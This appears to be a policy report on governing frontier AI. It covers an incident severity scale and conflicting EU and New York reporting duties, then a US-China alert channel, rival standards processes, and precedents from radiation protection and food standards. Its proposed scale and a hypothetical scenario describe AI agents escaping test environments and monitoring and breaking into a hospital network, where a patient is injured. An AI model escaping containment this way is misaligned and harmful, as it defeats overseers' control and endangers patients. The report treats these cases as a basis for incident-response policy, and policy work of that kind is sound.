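The International Nuclear Event Scale, which the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced in 1990, rates nuclear events, including near misses, by severity. It runs from 1 to 7, with 0 for events of no safety significance, and each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Officials in the country concerned consider the harm to people and the environment, the damage to radiation barriers inside the plant, and the loss of safety layers. An event that releases no radiation can still reach level 3 if almost nothing was left to prevent an accident.

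An AI scale could use the same idea. Level 1 might be an escape attempt that the test environment blocked. Level 2 would be an escape from that environment that monitoring stopped inside the company's network. Level 3 would be an agent reaching an outsider's system without causing serious harm, and levels 4 and above would be for serious harm. The Hugging Face break-in would be at least level 3 on this scale, although the state laws might not cover it.

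The comparison with nuclear power is limited because engineers can measure a release of radiation, but no common unit covers a stolen password, a manipulated election and a poisoned water supply. The safety layers of a nuclear plant are also relatively well understood, whereas a capable AI agent may get past several digital safeguards using a single method.

Severity is also hard to judge early. On the international nuclear event scale, Japan first rated the 2011 Fukushima accident at level 4, raised it to 5 within a week, and raised it to 7 only after a month. The scale is meant for explaining events to the public, and emergency services do not wait for a rating before they act. An AI protocol should likewise count the reporting deadline from when a developer reasonably suspects an incident, and let the developer correct the severity level later.

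### One event under two laws

This hypothetical accident happens in February 2027, when the New York law is in force. A Californian developer has signed the EU Code and sells its model in Europe and New York. During a test of new tools, an agent running on that model gets into the network of a company that operates hospitals in Dublin and New York. The deadlines below are in hours from the first alarm.

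| Hour | What happens | EU Code | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monitoring software flags odd traffic, and staff cut the agent's internet access. They do not know where it has been. | No clock is running. | No clock is running. |
| 6 | The hospitals call. Their medication software is down, and the logs show that the agent caused it. | The five-day clock for a cyber breach starts and ends at hour 126. If the disruption looks serious and irreversible, a report is due by hour 54. | Nobody is hurt, so the event is probably not yet a critical safety incident. |
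| 20 | A patient in New York receives a wrong dose and is injured. Doctors blame the outage. Other patients are still at risk. | A 15-day clock starts for the injury. | The emergency disclosure is due by hour 44 and the ordinary report by hour 92. |
| 72 | The software is working again. | The developer still owes the report on the cyber breach. | The developer has made the emergency disclosure but may still owe the ordinary report. |

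Read literally, the New York emergency rule applies too late. It covers critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but an event usually qualifies as a critical safety incident only after it has injured someone. Between hours 6 and 20, when a warning could do the most good, New York law may not require the developer to disclose anything. A sensible company would call the authorities anyway. California's law has the same gap.

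The two systems could also place conflicting demands on the developer. Suppose that at hour 30 an American court orders the company not to reveal how the agent got in, because the police suspect that an employee helped it. The Code requires the first report to describe the chain of events and lets the developer leave out information only as far as EU law requires, so the American order would not by itself justify the omission. The company would almost certainly obey the court, since the Code is voluntary, but it would then need another way to show the AI Office that it had met its duties under the AI Act.

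Fear of lawsuits could also lead a company to give New York and the AI Office different accounts of the same incident. The Code's signatories recognise that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the New York law contains no such statement. A company that expects a lawsuit in New York may therefore tell officials there as little as the law allows and send the AI Office a much fuller report.

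Staff also have to stop the agent without destroying the evidence. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that under the AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis. That rule does not cover general-purpose models as such, but a protocol could serve the same purpose by having the developer cut off the agent immediately and save a complete copy of the logs and the test environment before repairing anything.

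An advisory body could make it much easier to report an incident to several countries by creating a standard first alert. Within 24 hours of reasonably suspecting an incident, the developer would send every affected country the same page. It would state the time, the model, the systems affected, whether the incident was still going on, and whom to call. The page would not be an admission of fault and would leave out technical details that could help an attacker. Longer reports would follow under each country's law. Article 73 of the AI Act, in the text on ai-act-law.eu, already lets providers of high-risk systems file an incomplete first report and complete it later.

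The developer should also have to call the victim at once. In the example, the hospitals had to find the developer themselves, and the reporting rules in the three texts are about telling authorities. Victims may also need practical help. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Hugging Face tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so the company used an open Chinese model. A protocol could require developers to keep a contact who can give a verified victim access to a suitable model within an hour.

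### The channel between Washington and Beijing

If the hospitals had been in Shanghai, the Chinese government might have mistaken the accident for an American attack. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. The two sides kept export controls on chips out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and both governments announced the channel at the end of the summit (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

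*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' brief announcements, which differ slightly. The White House announced a channel for "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", and China's State Council announced one for "AI incidents". The two terms are supposed to mean the same thing, but neither government defined an incident. Bessent had earlier said the proposal covered incidents related to national security, which could be a much smaller set. The governments also set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The next exchange is due "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one.

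On 10 November Bessent told a gala in New York that the U.S.-China channel would carry rapid warnings about serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He planned to discuss it with Chinese officials at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen later that month, along with rules for testing large models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). A week later the talks had not yet taken place, and neither government had explained publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). It is unclear whether the talks took place before the end of the month.

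Analysts expect modest results. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". An alert channel is a smaller step that does not slow either country's developers, and each government gains if the other can tell an accident from an attack.

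The channel could still fail in a crisis. A government that warns its rival also reveals that one of its developers has lost control of an agent, and perhaps how the agent got through the rival's defences. The receiving government has to consider whether the warning might be a cover story for a deliberate attack. Early messages would be more believable if they included details the recipient could check, such as the addresses of the computers the agent used and the times of its connections. The two governments could also agree that a warning may name the affected system without explaining the flaw that let the agent in.

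An advisory body would not use the line itself, but it could draft the message format, propose a threshold for alerts, such as level 3 on the scale above, and design a drill. In a simple first drill, one side could send a test alert at an unannounced time, and both sides could record how long it took to reach someone with the authority to shut down an agent.

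## Who drafts a safety standard, and how is it agreed?

Two governments can agree on the wording of an alert, but a test standard for frontier models needs the consent of many more people, and how they reach agreement affects what the standard requires. In the hacking test described earlier, for example, an independent evaluator tries a model on 60 different simulated networks, and the model passes only if the 95% upper bound on its success rate is below 5%. Drafters could take such a rule through at least four procedures, modelled on those of existing or planned bodies.

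| Procedure | Who writes the text | Who has to agree | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| International standard (ISO/IEC) | Experts whom national standards bodies nominate | Two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, with at most a quarter of all votes against | 18 to 36 months under the rules, sometimes longer |
| EU Code of Practice | 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs | The chairs settle the text without a vote. The Commission and member states then judge whether it is adequate. | Just over nine months |
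| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Scientists whom governments and observer organisations nominate | All the governments present, line by line, for the summary | About four years for a major report |
| Industry body | People whom the companies choose | Whoever the founders decide | Possibly a few months |

### A formal international standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private organisations made up of national bodies. Their joint AI committee, SC 42, gives each participating country one vote, so a country with several frontier developers counts for no more than a country with none. SC 42 also has to wait for its members to propose work, as *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* points out. The hacking test would go through these steps:

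1. A national body proposes the standard, and the committee normally votes for 12 weeks. Two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must approve, and four or five countries, depending on the committee's size, must promise experts to do the work.
2. Those experts write a working draft. Their employers usually pay for their time, which favours large companies.
3. The participating countries comment on a committee draft for 8 to 16 weeks. The committee's leaders look for consensus, which means that no important group still strongly opposes a substantial point.
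4. National bodies vote on an enquiry draft for 12 weeks, including those outside the committee.
5. They vote yes or no on a final draft for eight weeks. The committee can skip this vote if the enquiry draft passed without technical changes.

Even at their shortest, these votes and comment periods add up to 40 weeks, before counting any time to write or correct the text.

Under the voting rule in step 4, a draft can fail even with more than two-thirds support. Suppose 30 participating countries vote on the hacking test, 21 in favour and 9 against. The draft has 70% support but fails because the 30% against it is over the limit. When only these 30 countries vote, any eight of them can block the draft. If ten countries from outside the committee also vote in favour, the share against falls to 22.5% and the draft passes.

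A drafter who needs those eight votes will be tempted to remove whatever those voters object to, most likely the 5% limit. The text might then require each developer to set "an appropriate limit". SC 42's 2023 standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, already works like this. An organisation must define its own criteria for acceptable risk, and an auditor can certify that it follows its procedures without judging how dangerous its models are. The committee designed the standard that way because the same text has to suit a hospital and a software company, but it shows that a formal standard may not contain a hard limit.

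SC 42 first met in April 2018 and published its basic standard on AI terms in July 2022. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* rated a globally inclusive process like SC 42's as high in legitimacy but low in expertise and in its ability to keep up with AI. ISO and IEC also sell most of their standards to fund their work, so a researcher checking whether a developer has followed one may have to pay to read it.

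The main reason to tolerate these drawbacks is that American and Chinese delegations both work in SC 42. There are few other places where they can negotiate the same technical text, and a definition or report format that both accept may be worth a three-year wait.

### Europe's late standards

The European Union has had a harder time producing standards for its AI Act. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards on ten subjects by 30 April 2025. The standards are meant to support the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, and do not deal specifically with frontier models. The organisations' joint committee, JTC 21, missed the deadline.

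JTC 21's task was unusually difficult because it had to turn protection of fundamental rights, rather than something like the strength of a ladder, into requirements that a company could check. It could not simply copy SC 42's international standards, because they mainly help an organisation manage its own risks, while the Act protects the people an AI system affects. Much of the drafting also depended on volunteers.

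In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures. A draft that passed the enquiry vote could be published without a final vote, and a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed texts. The new target date was the end of 2026. These measures save months, but they remove the last chance to reject a text that a small group has rewritten.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, partly because companies did not yet have the standards they needed. A government that wants to avoid such a delay could write into the rule a simple test that applies until the standard is ready.

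### The EU Code: no vote, but plenty of comments

The EU wrote its Code of Practice for general-purpose models much faster. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio. The process opened on 30 September 2024, and nearly 1,000 participants joined, including developers, academics, civil society groups and officials. Participants could comment on each draft and attend meetings, but the chairs decided what to change.

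The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline. The first draft was largely an outline with open questions. The safety part of the third draft had 16 commitments, which the chairs cut to ten in the final version after requests for a simpler text.

The most disputed change was to the list of risks that every signatory must assess. The second draft included large-scale illegal discrimination, and the third moved it to a list of risks that companies need only consider. The main argument for the change was that the AI Act ties "systemic risk" to the abilities of the most advanced models, whereas even a fairly simple system can discriminate. Civil society groups and some of the legislators who had negotiated the Act objected that the Act also protects fundamental rights. Both sides had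 reasonable arguments, and since there was no vote, the chairs had to decide.

Independent chairs could probably have kept a 5% limit in the hacking test over the objections of eight countries, but they would still have had to consider the companies, which were free not to sign. The Code's chairs let companies choose where each tier of risk begins. Campaigners complained that the leading developers had separate workshops with the chairs. Such meetings are useful because only the developers know some of the technical facts, but without a public record, outsiders can't tell whether the chairs made a change because of those facts or because of pressure. An advisory body that used independent chairs could publish the reason for every major change and name whoever asked for it.

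### Line by line at the IPCC

The IPCC assesses research on climate change and does not write standards, but it has the best-known procedure for getting governments to accept a scientific text. Governments first agree on an outline. Scientists write a draft for other experts to review, then a second draft for experts and governments. Finally, government delegates must all approve each sentence of the summary for policymakers. They accept the much longer chapters without negotiating the wording.

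In September 2017, the IPCC agreed the outline of its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, and it approved the summary in August 2021. The 234 authors received more than 78,000 review comments, and the final session lasted two weeks.

The authors attend that session and can reject a sentence that contradicts their chapters. This gives governments little power to add false claims, but they can still remove accurate material that is awkward for them. At a meeting in Berlin in April 2014 on the summary of a report about reducing emissions, governments cut figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. Some feared that the grouping would be used against them in treaty negotiations. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

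Governments find it hard to disown a summary that their delegates approved. The preliminary report of the UN's scientific panel on AI lacks this advantage because governments did not negotiate it line by line, but the panel published it about four months after first meeting. An advisory body could use line-by-line approval for a short statement of the main dangers every few years, but this would be a bad way to settle the hacking test. Diplomats have no special knowledge of how many tokens an agent needs, and they would be likely to contest any sentence that made their country's models look worse than another's.

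### The companies' own authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an industry body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers and gets its money from the industry. According to the Cato Institute, people from the industry help to write the rules, inspect firms and discipline or expel members. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA, reviews its rules and keeps authority over important decisions.

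Early versions of the AI plan included a supervisor too. Thomas (2026) recounts that he proposed a federally supervised body in April 2026 and that Google adopted the FINRA structure in June. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own version on 14 July. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that he wanted independent technical experts to review models within a body that the federal government would oversee. The industry would fund the body, which would develop tests with government agencies and national laboratories. Hassabis argued that the funding had to be large enough to attract good staff and buy sufficient computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

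The government's planned role was then dropped. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea, according to Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, writes that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

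On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) revealed that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. There was no public report of a launch by early December. The planned work includes four tasks, according to 李:

- support for outside testing before release
- rules for reporting incidents
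- ways to put the companies' earlier voluntary promises into practice
- a system for certifying independent auditors

The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself.

The Authority would be independent of government, but it is much less clear how independent it would be of its founders. The people the group discussed as scientific advisers include Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and Beth Barnes, who runs METR, a non-profit that tests models. The group had not yet contacted everyone on its list, so these names show only the kind of people it had in mind. The Authority's voting rule and enforcement powers are also unknown. FINRA can expel a broker, which can end the broker's business because American law requires most brokers to belong, but a developer that left the Authority could keep selling its models.

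Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reports. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. His worry is reasonable even if the founders are sincere. If the hacking test and a certified audit cost $10 million per model, they would add 0.5% to the cost of a $2 billion model and 20% to the cost of a $50 million one. The companies expect to leave Meta and many open-weight developers out of the first round of assessments, which spares those developers the expense for now, but they may later have to meet thresholds they had no part in writing.

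Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, Stan reports. Supervised self-regulation also has critics. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) refers to an earlier article in the same outlet that called bodies like FINRA opaque and unaccountable, but concludes that the model may suit frontier AI because the technology moves faster than federal rulemaking.

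The best argument for the Authority is speed, since three companies that already test their own models could probably agree on a first hacking test within months. But they may not represent the industry. In July 2026 the chip company Nvidia launched a separate alliance with 37 founding members, including Microsoft and Hugging Face. The Next Web notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were not among them. If both groups write tests, an advisory body could compare them in public and recommend the better parts of each.

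### The American government's centre

The United States already has a government body that works on tests and standards, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, calls it industry's main contact in the government for testing and joint research on commercial systems.

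In early 2026 the centre launched an initiative on standards for AI agents. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three parts: helping industry develop standards and the United States lead in international standards bodies, supporting open-source protocols for agents (technical rules that let programs communicate), and researching agents' security and identity. Agents' identity matters for safety as well as commerce, because a company that finds an unknown agent in its network needs to know whom to contact. The centre set short deadlines for outside comments, between 9 March and 2 April according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

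The centre has also drafted guidance on measuring uplift, which is how much more a model helps a person do something, such as make a weapon, than the tools they already have. The draft could fill a gap in the testing network's July guide. NIST is taking comments on it until 22 February 2027.

The centre's independence and resources are in doubt. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent head. By August it had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models performed. Two former officials said that the government had recently asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that in October the administration also planned to move three senior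 officials to the White House.

Supporters of the change think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics fear officials could soften its findings to please the industry. Other countries will find it hard to judge who is right while the results are secret. They can still use the centre's draft methods, because they can examine them without trusting the people who wrote them.

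### Drafting time and the age of a standard

OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra eight weeks after it publicly released GPT-5.6. The minimum voting and comment periods for an ISO/IEC standard take five times as long. The newest models' scores on the CyberGym test more than tripled in roughly a year. If a committee had chosen this test at the start of that year, the test would have become nearly useless for telling the best models apart before the committee could publish its standard.

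A standard also goes on ageing after publication. Let *f* be the time between the last technical change and publication, and *P* the time until the next edition comes out. The content is *f* old on publication day and *f* + *P* old just before its replacement, so its average age in use is

*f* + *P*/2.

ISO and IEC usually review a standard after five years, although a committee can start earlier. If a revision then takes two years, *P* is 84 months. The other numbers in the table are illustrative.

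| Method | *f* (months) | *P* (months) | Average age (months) | Greatest age (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal standard on the usual cycle | 12 | 84 | 54 | 96 |
| The same, published in half the time after the last change | 6 | 84 | 48 | 90 |
| The same, revised twice as often | 12 | 42 | 33 | 54 |
| Technical annex revised every six months | 2 | 6 | 5 | 8 |

Publishing the text faster saves six months on average, while revising it twice as often saves 21 months. Drafters worried about the pace of AI should therefore care more about making a text easy to replace than about finishing the first one quickly.

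### Ways to keep a standard current

The simplest remedy is to put the requirements that should last in the main text and the technical details in an annex. For the hacking test, the main text would require an independent evaluator, a pass before release and a signed decision. The annex would specify the 60 networks, the toolkit and the computing budget. A small technical group could change the annex after 30 days of public comment, while changes to the main text would need the full procedure.

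The 5% limit should stay in the main text, although it is a number. It sets how much danger the public has to accept, and a technical group should not be able to raise it to 10% in a routine update. The group could still weaken the limit indirectly by choosing harder networks for the model to attack, because a model that succeeds less often looks safer. The group should run several existing models on the old and new versions of the test and publish both sets of results.

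If the annex expires after 12 months unless the group renews it, the group has to look at it again, and an obsolete test can't stay in place through neglect. But members who dislike testing could get rid of the test just by delaying the renewal. The main text could prevent this by allowing only restricted releases while no valid annex exists, which would give developers a reason to want the renewal.

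When nobody yet knows whether a test works, drafters can issue a provisional specification. ISO's version, the Publicly Available Specification, needs less agreement than a full standard. It lasts three years, and ISO can extend it once, then must withdraw it or turn it into a more permanent document. In January 2019 ISO issued one for hazards in cars that arise when nothing has broken, for example when a working sensor misreads the road. A full standard replaced it in 2022. Three years is too long for a frontier AI test, so an advisory body could issue its first version for one year and ask laboratories to report every fault they find in it.

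Scheduled reviews work best when certain events can trigger an earlier review. The technical group could meet every six months, and within two weeks if a model succeeds on more than 80% of the test's tasks, if two laboratories reach opposite verdicts, or if a serious incident involves an ability the test missed.

If tests change often, a score under version 4 of a test may not be comparable with one under version 3, and small developers may struggle to keep up. The group could publish changes on two fixed dates a year and let developers finish under the old version any test they have already begun. However, if the old version has a fault that makes a dangerous model look safe, the developer would have to repeat the test before release.

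## How have advisory bodies in other fields influenced national rules?

Even an up-to-date standard has no effect unless governments and companies choose to follow it. Radiation protection, nuclear safety, food and finance have had international advisory bodies for decades. Some of their advice is now law almost everywhere, but these bodies have also failed to persuade some of the most powerful governments.

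### A radiation limit that most countries adopted

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) is a group of scientists and is legally a British charity. No treaty obliges a government to follow its recommendations. According to its history page, ICRP began at a radiology congress in 1928, amid growing concern in the medical community about the effects of radiation. Its members later came from both sides of the Cold War. The commission that produced its 1990 recommendations included members in Moscow, Taiyuan, Lodz and New York State (ICRP, 1991).

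Its most influential number is the annual limit on a worker's radiation dose. The dose is measured in millisieverts (mSv), a unit that accounts for how harmful each kind of radiation is and which organs it reaches. Natural sources give the average person about 2.4 mSv a year.

In 1977 the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) recommended limiting workers' radiation dose to 50 mSv a year. *Assessment of Technical Issues and Feedback*, a 2012 staff paper from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains the reasoning. The ICRP compared the risk of fatal cancer from radiation with the risk of accidental death in industries that people considered safe, about 1 in 10,000 a year. A dose of 10 mSv carried roughly that risk, and the ICRP expected most workers to receive less than 10 mSv under the 50 mSv limit.

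Later studies, especially of people who survived the atomic bombs in Japan, suggested that radiation was more dangerous than the ICRP had assumed. In 1990 it therefore tried to keep a worker's total dose below 1,000 mSv, a level it associated with about a 5% risk of fatal cancer and other serious harm. Spread over 50 working years, this gives

1,000 mSv / 50 = 20 mSv a year.

Under the old limit, a worker could have reached the same total in 20 years. The new limit is an average over five years, so a worker may receive up to 50 mSv in one year if the five-year total stays within 100 mSv. The new limit depends on a moral judgement as well as on science, since no study can show that a 5% risk is too much for a worker to bear. The ICRP had no authority to impose that judgement on anyone, but most governments accepted it.

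| Year | Text | Limit for workers | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | ICRP recommendations | 20 mSv a year averaged over five years, and at most 50 in any year | Nobody |
| 1996 | Basic Safety Standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | The same | The IAEA's own work, and states in projects it assists |
| 1996 | Directive of Euratom, the EU's nuclear community | 100 mSv over five years, and at most 50 in any year | Member states, which had until May 2000 to change their laws |
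| 1999 | British regulations | 20 mSv in a calendar year, with averaging in special cases | Employers in Britain |
| 2013 | New Euratom directive | 20 mSv in any year, with averaging in special cases | Member states, which had until February 2018 |

The IAEA's main role in this was to turn scientific advice into text that regulators could copy. Gonzalez, then a senior IAEA safety official, wrote that UN organisations promptly began to review their own standards after the ICRP changed its advice. The agency has continued this practice. *International basic safety standards* states that the current edition follows the approach and terminology of the ICRP's 2007 recommendations, and that countries can use it as a reference for their own regulations. The directive then required EU members to adopt such regulations. Even so, nearly ten years passed between the ICRP's decision and the first European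 deadline.

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) later wrote that nearly all countries had adopted its 1990 limits in their legislation. ICRP had an interest in saying so, but staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission agreed in 2012 that most other nations had some version of the limits. It is harder to tell how much the limits reduced workers' doses. According to the UN's scientific committee on radiation, the average dose of monitored workers in the nuclear fuel industry fell from 4.4 mSv a year in the late 1970s to 1.0 in the early 2000s. But much of that fall came before any country had adopted the 1990 limit for workers, and doses also fell at reactors in the United States, which never adopted it.

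### Why the United States kept 50 millisieverts

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was rewriting its radiation rules when the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) published new advice. According to the NRC, its 1991 rule cut the limit for the general public from 5 mSv to 1 mSv, as the ICRP recommended, but set the limit for workers at 50 mSv instead of the recommended 20. The NRC argued that most workers were already far below the limit because employers also had to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA).

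Twenty years later the NRC's staff called the United States an "outlier" and recommended a limit of 20 mSv, with permission to exceed it in particular cases. Most American workers would not have noticed, but a small number, mainly in medicine and industrial radiography (the use of radiation to inspect things like welds), regularly received more. Almost all the organisations that the staff consulted opposed the change:

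- Hospitals warned that some doctors would give up nuclear medicine. Some medical licensees even predicted that staff would take off their radiation badges as they neared the limit.
- Radiography companies would need more trained people for each job.
- Some employers feared lawsuits, because a lower limit might imply that they had been working unsafely for years.
- A five-year average would require records that followed workers from one employer to the next.

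The staff answered that inspectors should deal with workers who take off their badges, whatever the limit is, and that a safe dose does not depend on how strong a radiation source a company prefers. They proposed a simple annual limit to avoid the record-keeping problem. But the NRC's commissioners rejected the lower limit in December 2012. The agency then asked for comments on adopting some of the ICRP's newer methods and terms. It received over 90 individual letters and almost 3,000 form letters, most of them opposed. It dropped the project in 2016 on the grounds that existing rules provided adequate protection (NRC, 2016).

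American law made this outcome more likely. Before the NRC imposes a new requirement on existing plants, it normally has to show a substantial increase in protection that justifies the cost. Agreement with other countries has advantages, such as making it easier for workers to move between them, but that test gives them little weight.

Reactor operators reduced their workers' doses anyway. The NRC's staff credited the sharing of good methods within the industry, and rankings and insurance that gave operators a reason to outperform each other. Radiography companies had no such rankings, and the doses of many of their workers depended simply on how many jobs they did. The US Energy Department, which has its own radiation rules, also kept a legal limit of 50 mSv, but it required senior managers to approve any dose above 20 mSv, and almost nobody exceeded that level.

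In July 2026 the NRC proposed to abolish ALARA. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the Energy Department had already stopped using it. The NRC argues that ALARA has no clear stopping point, so companies spend too much to avoid very small doses and inspectors enforce it inconsistently. NRC (2026) emphasised that the annual limits would remain, but under the proposal employers could plan for a worker to exceed the limit in one year if the total over several years stayed low enough. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* puts the ceiling at twice the annual limit.

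The US regulator originally said it did not need a lower dose limit because it already applied the principle of keeping exposures "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). If the proposal becomes final, the United States will have neither the lower limit nor ALARA. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) designed the two to work together, but it could not require countries to adopt both.

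In 2011 the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) recommended cutting the radiation limit for the lens of the eye from 150 mSv a year to an average of 20 mSv a year, because cataracts were appearing at lower doses than expected. ORSIF's *International Framework Comparison*, a table from an American group concerned with radiation safety in hospitals, shows that the EU adopted the lower limit. The American limit is still 150 mSv a year.

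### How "safety culture" spread after Chernobyl

An advisory body's ideas can spread more widely than its numerical recommendations, because a government can adopt an idea without changing much. The International Nuclear Safety Group (INSAG) advises the head of the IAEA and has no power over any nuclear plant. It introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. Plant managers and regulators began to use the term, but nobody had said exactly what it meant or how to tell whether a plant had it.

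In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), INSAG defined safety culture as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that makes safety an overriding priority, so that safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance". The members expected every organisation to reply, "But this is what we do already", so they added a long list of questions that organisations could use to examine themselves. The IAEA followed this with *Examples of Safety Culture Practices* (1997).

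Safety culture was slow to enter binding law. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety mentions it only in the preamble, which creates no duty. Twenty years later, a Euratom directive required EU members to make regulators and plant operators promote it. By then the term was in general use. The *Safety culture* page of Energoatom, Ukraine's nuclear operator, defines it in almost the same words as INSAG. Britain's railways also use the concept, though *What is safety culture?*, from the rail safety body RSSB, notes that there is still no universal definition.

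It is hard to show that all this made plants safer. The best evidence comes from a 2014 study by Stephanie Morrow, Kenneth Koves and Valerie Barnes, who compared a survey of staff at 63 American nuclear sites with the sites' safety records. Sites whose staff rated the safety culture more highly tended to have fewer problems. But staff may give their plant a low rating because it has had problems, so the study does not show whether a better culture led to fewer problems.

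Japan's government and nuclear companies had endorsed safety culture for years before the Fukushima accident in 2011, but the Japanese parliament's investigation called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the operator, the regulator and the government. A company can train its staff in safety culture and still ignore a warning about tsunami risk. An AI norm such as "build a strong safety culture" would have the same weakness unless evaluators could check specific behaviour, like how often managers delay a release because an employee has raised a concern.

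INSAG's 1986 report on Chernobyl relied heavily on the Soviet government's account and wrongly put most of the blame on the plant's operators. In 1992, with better information, INSAG gave much more weight to faults in the reactor's design. An advisory body that depends on a developer's account of an AI accident could easily make the same mistake.

### How a trade agreement gave food standards force

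The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two UN agencies set up in 1963, publishes food standards, including maximum residues of drugs in meat. Its members are governments, which may ignore the standards it adopts. A British minister told parliament in October 1995 that Codex residue limits were not binding on members (Hansard, 1995).

Ignoring Codex standards became riskier for countries when a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety and animal and plant health took effect on 1 January 1995. The standards themselves did not have to be rewritten. According to *The SPS Agreement of the World Trade Organization* (2024), the trade system had recognised Codex as the forum for food safety standards. If a country's rule conforms to a Codex standard, the WTO presumes that the rule is lawful. If the rule is stricter, the country needs a scientific justification, and another country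 can challenge it.

The first major test was over growth hormones for cattle, which American farmers used widely and Europe had banned. Resources' *Implications of the hormone controversy for international food safety standards* describes how Codex members voted in July 1991 not to set limits for four hormones, although Codex's own scientific advisers had found them safe under specified conditions. Setting limits would in effect have approved the hormones. European delegates argued that farmers did not need them and consumers did not want them.

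The Codex Alimentarius Commission returned to the question in July 1995, six months after the trade agreement took effect. According to its official record, a European proposal to postpone the decision failed by 31 votes to 28. The United States then asked for a secret ballot, and the members adopted the limits by 33 to 29, with 7 abstentions. The European Community's observer protested that a secret vote contradicted the commission's promise of more transparency, and suggested that the Community might rethink its participation. Several European governments distanced themselves from that threat.

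The same record shows that delegates grew more cautious about minor texts. France reserved its position on some cereal standards because the WTO might use even their optional provisions as a reference. Members also noted that material in an "advisory" appendix could count as a standard under the trade rules. They complained that the meeting was too short, partly because Codex texts now mattered more.

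The United States and Canada took the European ban to the WTO in 1996, and the first panel ruled against Europe in 1997. According to *European Ban on Hormone-Treated Beef Violates World Trade Organization*, an account by the campaign group Earthjustice, the panel required Europe either to adopt the international standards or to produce scientific evidence of a risk. On appeal in January 1998, the WTO's judges reversed part of this, holding that a country may choose more protection than Codex recommends and need not copy its standards. But Europe still lost, because it had not based the ban on a proper assessment of the risk.

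Europe kept its ban on hormone-treated beef despite the WTO ruling against it. In 1999 the WTO allowed the United States to impose extra tariffs on $116.8 million of European goods a year. The two sides later settled on a quota for imports of hormone-free beef. Because a binding agreement referred to the advisory body's standards, departing from them could lead to trade penalties, but a large enough market could accept the penalties and keep its own rules.

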